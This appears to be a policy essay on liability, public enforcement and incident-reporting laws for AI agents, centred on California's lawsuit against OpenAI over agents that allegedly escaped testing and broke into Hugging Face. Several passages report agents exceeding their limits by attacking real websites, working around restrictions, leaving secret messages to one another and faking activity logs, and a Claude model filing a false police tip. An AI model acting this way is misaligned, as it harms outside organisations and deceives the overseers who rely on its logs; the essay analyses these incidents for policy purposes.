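| RISE Act | Immunity when licensed professionals use a system | Not known to have passed |

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

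Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large harms, but no insurer could cover the largest. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for the risk of those harms before they happen. If an agent caused a small harm that revealed a risk of an uninsurable one, the court would order the developer to pay punitive damages on top of compensating the victim. The punitive damages would reflect the disaster that might have occurred.

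Suppose a flaw gives an agent a 1% chance each year of causing a $10m break-in and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100bn more than the developer could pay. The unpaid part of the catastrophe has an expected cost of $10m a year. Because a break-in happens only once in a hundred years on average, courts would have to award $1bn in punitive damages for each one to make the developer face that cost. A large developer could pay this, so the threat would be credible. The possibility of winning that much would also give victims like Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue.

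The main objection is that no court can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 0.001%, the right award would be $100m rather than $1bn. American law is another obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or reckless indifference. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $1bn award is 100 times. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide small incidents, since admitting to a $10m break-in could cost them $1bn.

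### Compensation funds and personal liability

A no-fault compensation fund pays victims without determining who was careless. Haykel's examples include the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by the industry and has paid out more than $4bn since the 1980s. A fund for AI agents could pay people harmed by a bankrupt company or by an agent that nobody could trace. They would not need to understand how the agent worked or find a lawyer willing to sue its developer.

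A shared compensation fund creates moral hazard if every developer pays the same contribution, because a careless one gains nothing by improving. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others. Contributions could vary with risk, but there is too little data on agents' failures to set them accurately. The American oil spill fund can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill. This preserves deterrence for companies that can pay, but the fund is no better able than a victim to collect from a bankrupt company.

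Personal liability would penalise the people who make the decisions. An executive who orders a dangerous test risks other people's money, and may have changed jobs by the time the harm occurs. Damages against an individual would cover hardly any of a $1bn loss, and the company or its insurer might pay them, but nobody else can serve a prison sentence for the executive. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake, though he notes that such penalties are costly for society to impose. The FRONTIER Act would use criminal penalties narrowly, for wilful violations of an emergency order restricting a dangerous model. A developer that broke such an order could also face a penalty of up to $10m per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

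The main objection to criminal liability for executives is that they might protect themselves instead of the public. OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about poor monitoring. If such an email could help send its recipient to prison, executives would have good reason to discourage staff from writing one. A rule that punished leaders for failing to ask about known dangers would reduce this problem, but prosecutors would still have to prove what each person knew.

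### The case against heavier liability

Critics fear that these remedies will make companies too cautious. Ramakrishnan warns that even negligence liability may have this effect, because courts make mistakes and a careful company must still pay its lawyers. His example is an open model that is good at cyberattacks. Its release might help defenders more than attackers, but the attackers' victims could sue the developer. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

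Heavier liability could also favour large companies. A legal department costs much the same whether it protects one product or fifty, and a verdict that a large developer could pay from a month's revenue might close a small one. But small companies also benefit from being unable to pay in full. At a 2% risk of a $1bn harm, a company with only $50m faces an expected cost of $1m, compared with $20m for a rival that could pay the whole amount. Liability may therefore drive out careful small companies that fear an unjust lawsuit and leave careless ones that never expected to pay.

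Larger awards would also give companies more reason not to investigate their own risks. A test that shows an agent escaping its restrictions helps engineers fix the fault, but after an accident it also helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that switching to strict liability would not solve this, because proof of bad conduct would still tend to increase the award. He rejects abolishing punitive damages as a solution because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

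These objections are most persuasive against simply increasing damages. A company with $50m that already expects to lose everything will not change its behaviour if the damages rise from $1bn to $3bn. The increase will change the behaviour of a rich developer facing an ordinary claim, but liability already deters that kind of defendant best.

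## Can government lawsuits supply the threat that private lawsuits do not?

Heavier damages don't deter companies if no victim sues, and no victim seems to have sued over the Hugging Face break-in. A government can investigate, sue or seek penalties itself without waiting for a victim to go to court. This public enforcement raises q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the break-in and similar incidents. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the case, so the state's account of what OpenAI did is still an allegation.

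### Suing without a victim

In a negligence case, the dental clinic would have to prove what it lost and who caused the loss. Bonta's main claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private person can sue under this law only after losing money or property through the practice, but Bonta, as attorney general, can sue without having lost anything. To prove deception, he only has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public.

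Private groups are trying to use the same law. In the week before California sued, four advocacy groups drew up a case against five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order but no money. The developers can reply that the groups have lost no money or property. If a judge agrees, the case will end before the court considers how safe the agents were.

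A government can also combine harms that are too small to sue over separately. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the state's complaint, involving RubyGems (a library of code that programmers share), the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. These incidents can count against OpenAI even if none of the organisations affected hires a lawyer.

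An attorney general can demand evidence before deciding whether to sue, but a private victim usually has to sue first. In September, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, and he sued 47 days later.

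According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, the investigation revealed more than 50 incidents that the public did not know about. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and some may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

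### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised that its tests ran in secure environments under constant oversight, but then removed safeguards from dangerous models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to do the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework.

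The deception claim may encourage vaguer promises about testing as well as safer tests, because a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of breaking a promise. The state reduces this problem by also challenging the testing itself.

It does so partly through a claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. The state argues that another loss of control could endanger almost any service that depends on a computer or an internet connection. It also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to the economists' reason for liability.

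The nuisance claim looks weaker than the deception claim, because a judge might see the break-ins as separate wrongs against particular organisations. But California courts have applied the doctrine broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting its use inside homes.

California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI ran the test, and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Clément Delangue had emphasised how new the attack was. California's account is more useful for deterrence because it treats the break-in as the result of decisions that OpenAI's managers could have made differently.

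California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. If this is true, the state's power to demand documents is weaker than it looks, because the state must ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas and a company can gain months by resisting.

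OpenAI gives a different account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says that the company has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has published technical and independent reports, notified organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

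Pusateri's argument that every lab has the problem works better as a complaint about fairness than as a legal defence. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. He held the tugs' owners at fault even though carrying a radio was not yet the general custom, because a whole industry can be careless. Rival labs' conduct also has no bearing on whether OpenAI told the truth about its own tests.

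### How large could the penalty be?

California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. It has sued two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The law does not define a single violation, so the court has to decide what to count. These are some of the possibilities, using figures from the complaint:

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
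|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75m | $3.5m |
| Actions by those agents in the attack | 17,600 | $44m | $88m |

The court can also set a lower amount per violation after considering how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford.

A court might count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302m under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations, most of them individual pieces of marketing. But OpenAI made its promises about testing mainly in general publications, and a court may be unwilling to treat every reader as a separate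 violation.

The method of counting greatly affects deterrence. Suppose again that better monitoring would have cut the chance of the break-in by 10 percentage points. A company certain to pay $400,000 would value that monitoring at $40,000, which would not pay for one engineer for long. A company certain to pay $88m would value it at $8.8m. If the chance of the penalty were only 30%, these figures would fall to $12,000 and $2.6m. The company has to decide how much to spend on monitoring without knowing which method a court will choose.

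Even $88m is small for OpenAI. By the end of 2025 its revenue was running at more than $20bn a year, or $88m in less than two days.

California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up its profits from the alleged violations. Neither remedy is likely to help Hugging Face much. OpenAI did not receive the money that Hugging Face spent rebuilding its systems, so it has nothing to return. The profit from an internal test is hard to calculate, because the test may have contributed a little to several later products. Civil penalties go to the government, so a successful case could make OpenAI more careful without compensating anyone its agents harmed.

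### Why a court order may matter more

The state's most important request is probably an injunction, a court order requiring a company to do something or stop doing it. Bonta wants one that would end the allegedly unlawful practices. A judge might, for example, require OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, or forbid it from removing safeguards until an outside expert has checked that the test environment is sealed.

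A company that faces only a penalty can still decide that a precaution costs too much, but an injunction takes that choice away, and a company that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. In this respect an injunction works like safety regulation, although it applies only to the company that lost the case.

An injunction can be expensive for a developer if it delays a launch. Suppose a new model would add 5% to a company's annual revenue of $20bn. A court order that delayed the launch by a month would cost the company about $83m in revenue, nearly as much as the highest penalty in the table. A developer that expects such an order after a serious incident has a much stronger reason to prevent the incident than one that expects only the penalty.

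California also wants OpenAI to abate the alleged nuisance, meaning remove the danger, which can also be expensive. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15bn into a fund for making homes safe. The appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305m. It is less clear what an abatement fund would pay for here. It might cover security checks at organisations that OpenAI's agents had entered, but the state would have to persuade a judge that the danger there continues.

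OpenAI can relax voluntary security measures whenever it likes, which weakens any argument that it needs no injunction because it has already tightened its security. According to Headwaters Wire, California says that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. The company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Under an injunction, a judge could have made it produce evidence first.

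This remedy's main weakness is that judges know far less than developers about testing AI agents. An order to test "safely" would be too vague to enforce, and a detailed one could be out of date within months. An injunction against OpenAI alone would also give its rivals an advantage if they could keep testing with fewer precautions. The advocacy groups' case against five developers would partly avoid this problem, if the groups can show they have a right to sue.

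### Other states and the federal government

On 4 August, before California responded to the break-in, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter. In it, the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, complained that the company had never confirmed that its test environment was isolated. The group demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

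The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI did not have to stop anything. The demand for records probably had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks punishment for it in a later case. Alabama then went further on its own with a subpoena, which is part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

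The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on reports by CBS News and ABC News, says the inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission planned to seek information from the companies and from METR, one of the groups that studied the agents' behaviour in the break-in. It has not said publicly what conduct it is examining and has made no finding against any company.

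The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. An investigation that ended in such an order would therefore do more to deter a company's second incident than its first.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, about six weeks before the break-in, over ChatGPT rather than agents. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims. Four concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, and the other six cover public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation, product liability and negligence. Boone reports that at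 least eight states were suing OpenAI over the chatbot by mid-November.

The Florida case could still affect agents in two ways. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, people harmed by an agent that a company sells may find it easier to claim compensation without proving carelessness. This would not help people harmed by an internal test. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and an executive may care about a sum that would hardly affect the company.

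### Delay and the choice of targets

California sued only four months after the break-in, but the rest of the case may take years. The state began its case against Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled in 2022. The lead paint case took 19 years from the first complaint to the settlement. An executive deciding this week whether to delay a test may not give much weight to a penalty that could come in the 2030s, when somebody else may be running the company. Investigations affect companies sooner because they cost money and take up managers' time from the start.

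Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and in most states they are elected. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the officials who signed the August letter are Republicans, and that Republican attorneys general had already written to Altman in May about OpenAI's nonprofit status. Bonta is a Democrat, and the interest from both parties makes it harder for OpenAI to escape enforcement by winning over one of them. But it also suggests that OpenAI attracts lawsuits partly because it is famous. A small business whose agent wiped a clinic's records would be a much less attractive target, so public enforcement probably raises q most for the best-known developers and hardly at all for obscure deployers.

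Federal enforcement also depends on politics. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the investigation became public a day after AI companies signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes the accord as nonbinding, with commitments to more internal oversight and independent audits. An administration that prefers voluntary promises may not press a hard case against companies that have just made them. The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal to treat some state AI laws as pre-empted could also weaken the states that are more willing to sue.

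Officials can negotiate instead of suing. In October 2025, after an investigation of about a year and a half, California Attorney General Bonta let OpenAI restructure its business in return for concessions. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) includes a promise that "safety will be prioritized". The break-in happened nine months later. A private victim could not have extracted such a concession, but such a general promise gives a company little reason to delay a particular test.

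In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged Bonta to reopen the agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). They argued mainly that the agreement did not protect OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition could not make him act, and the public generally cannot force an attorney general to bring a case. He also has to hear about an incident before he can decide what to do, and by California's count OpenAI had not made most of its own incidents public.

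## What must companies report after an agent incident, and does reporting deter?

The company whose agent caused an incident may be the only one that knows about it, and officials can't investigate incidents they don't know about. A reporting duty requires the company to tell the government about certain incidents by a deadline. In the deterrence condition, this can raise q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay, because officials can investigate or alert victims, who can then sue. If the report becomes public, it can also raise R, the company's own losses, by informing customers and investors. Insurers could use the reports to set prices, and other developers could fix the same weakness before it harms anyone.

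A modest rise in q can change whether a company buys a safeguard. In the earlier example, a company with a 30% chance of paying for the harm refused a $2m safeguard. If a reporting duty raised that chance to 45%, the safeguard would save the company an expected $2.25m, so the company would buy it.

A reporting duty may also force managers to learn what their staff already know. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about them or understand their importance. If the law had required a report within 15 days, somebody would probably have had to explain the discovery to the company's lawyers by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

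The best evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from data breach laws, not AI. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that American laws requiring companies to notify the victims of data breaches cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Some of that effect may come from people protecting themselves after a warning, rather than from companies taking more care. The new AI laws do not require companies to notify victims.

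### When it is safer not to know

A duty to report incidents once a company discovers them can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose monitoring software costs a developer $1m a year and saves it $2m by preventing accidents, so the developer would buy it. If the software would also uncover incidents that the developer must report, and those reports would add $3m to its expected damages, the developer would do better without the software, and the duty would have made its agents more dangerous.

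Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a similar problem with risk assessments. A company has a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all, if it must report only what its assessments find and no rule sets a minimum standard for them. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem early.

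A company that has found a problem may still not report it. For example, a developer's agents might do $20m of damage to outsiders who don't know whom to blame. If the outsiders have a 10% chance of recovering their losses without a report and a 40% chance with one, reporting adds $6m to the developer's expected damages. A $1m penalty for silence would be too small to make the developer report, even if the penalty were certain.

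Keeping reports confidential reduces the damages a developer can expect to pay as a result of reporting. If a confidential report raised outsiders' chance of recovering damages by only three percentage points, it would add $0.6m to the expected damages. A $1m penalty for not reporting would then be enough to make the developer report if it thought its chance of being caught was above 60%. But confidentiality also leaves most victims unpaid, so the developer has less reason to prevent the damage. Lawmakers have to choose between learning more about incidents and making the company that caused each one pay more.

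### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500m.

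A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which can take any of four forms:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
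4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count as property damage, though it is often uncertain whether it does in a negligence claim.

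The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1m per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but does not face this penalty.

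The public can't request the reports under California's open-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, so filing a report about the Hugging Face break-in would not by itself have let Hugging Face know whose agents were responsible.

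Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides for them and for developers. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could have used it, although the office is only required to review developers' reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation of the law. This makes it riskier for a developer to hide an incident, because anyone who knows about it could report it.

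New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident, with shorter deadlines and higher penalties for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's amended RAISE Act, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
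|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after confirming an incident or having reason to believe in one | 72 hours after having reason to believe in one |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
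| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Annual summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

The "reason to believe" test makes it harder for a developer to postpone a report by leaving its investigation unfinished, but it does not help if the developer never collected the facts. All three laws address this indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which could reveal that a company does little of the monitoring it claims to do.

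These laws don't cover most companies that deploy agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only uses another company's model, or builds an application on it, is not a frontier developer. The retailer whose agent wiped the dental clinic's records would not have to report the incident. A company like Cursor wouldn't have to report one either, unless it had trained a large enough model of its own. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a capable model trained efficiently. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

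Enforcement of SB 53 is largely untested. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little, since a developer chooses its own safety plan and must then follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

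### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Arnold and Llerena went through the four categories soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report. The first and third categories require death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. The second requires catastrophic harm, far beyond the cost of rebuilding part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The remaining category, deception, has three parts.

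The first part is whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain, because the agents might have just used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is stronger now. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deception than getting through a gap in the controls does, although a lawyer could still argue that the agents were trying to mislead only the software that scored the test, not OpenAI.

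The second part is whether the evaluation exception applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats SB 53 as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a sealed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception itself. Under KQED's reading, a developer could also avoid reporting almost anything by calling the work an evaluation.

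The third part is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of an event that kills 50 people or costs $1bn. But SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. A cautious company could reasonably have reported it.

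The state took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs, and no court has considered the question. Still, a developer deciding whether to report a similar incident can now cite his statement.

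Arnold and Llerena object more to the test's design than to its result. A developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk until someone investigates it, and reports are meant to produce that information. They would make companies report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would use the narrow categories only for more burdensome disclosures.

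OpenAI announced the break-in a day after tracing it to its own agents, well within even New York's 72-hour limit, so an ordinary reporting deadline would not have made it disclose any sooner. A broader duty to report would have mattered more for the message board in May and the German wiki, which nobody outside the company had yet linked to OpenAI.

### Attempts to widen California's law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) considers whether the safeguards OpenAI wants would burden smaller competitors. A company that has already paid for better monitoring has an obvious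 interest in making its rivals pay for it too, but that doesn't make the request a bad one, since the public may benefit if rivals improve their monitoring. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* explains that the company's preferred long-term arrangement is a single national system in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced models.

California has not yet changed the incident categories, even in the two AI auditing laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 is the bill on private auditors described earlier, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 2029. These laws may eventually help the state check what developers tell it.

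Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety rules on 18 September (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his administration recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent tests during training as well as before release, and letting the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

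Even if the categories changed, the reports would still be confidential and the penalty would still be low. But deterrence was not the law's main aim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later policies, and says California must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Confidential reports can serve that purpose well even if they do little to deter anyone.

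### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. They cover deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Unlike the American laws, they apply even without dozens of victims or $1bn of damage.

One reporting duty, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, falls on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring staff or running a power grid. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then,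 Article 73 probably has little practical effect. Even afterwards, it would usually not cover an ordinary office agent like the retailer's.

The other duty, in Article 55, matters more for the leading developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20bn of revenue, 3% is $600m, compared with California's maximum of $1m per violation.

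A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for developers that sign it, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is unclear whether the code would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased model led the attack and the AI Act generally excludes models still in development and not yet on the market. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so if OpenAI already offered that model in Europe, it could not rely on the exclusion for the whole incident.

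### How well does voluntary disclosure work?

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

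One case shows the risk of letting companies decide when to report incidents. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If detectives had followed the tip, they could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person without knowing that an AI had made it up.

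No American reporting law would clearly have shortened that delay. The tip injured nobody, and a false statement to the police is not the same as deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. A 15-day deadline would also have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it would not have covered the time before that. For small harms like this, requiring companies to keep and check records of what their agents do on outside websites might achieve more than a reporting deadline.

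Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the cases and for accepting a burdensome restriction on its own tests. Voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to safer practices without a court or regulator. But outsiders can't tell how complete such disclosure is. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its losses of control.

Comparing companies is even harder, because a developer that has announced nothing may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose incidents. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped a test environment. Mission Local later listed Meta among the companies that had reported unauthorised access to outside systems. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that come forward will face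 more scrutiny than those that don't. If customers punished every disclosure, developers would learn to stop disclosing.

### Lessons from aviation and self-driving cars

Aviation has dealt with this problem by protecting people who report. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

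The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports against them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

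The ASRS gives pilots a reason to report near misses that nobody else would have noticed. A similar system for AI agents might have encouraged OpenAI's staff to tell other developers about the message board in May. But two differences make the ASRS harder to copy. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they want the hazard fixed, whereas an AI developer's staff rarely suffer when an agent breaks into somebody else's server. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity.

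American regulators took a tougher approach to automated vehicles. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or advanced driver-assistance system had been in use shortly beforehand. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them, until the agency extended the deadline to five days in 2025. Whether a crash must be reported depends on visible facts, such as whether an airbag opened or somebody went to hospital. A company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault or deceptive before reporting. NHTSA publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential details.

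On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5m penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10bn on it.

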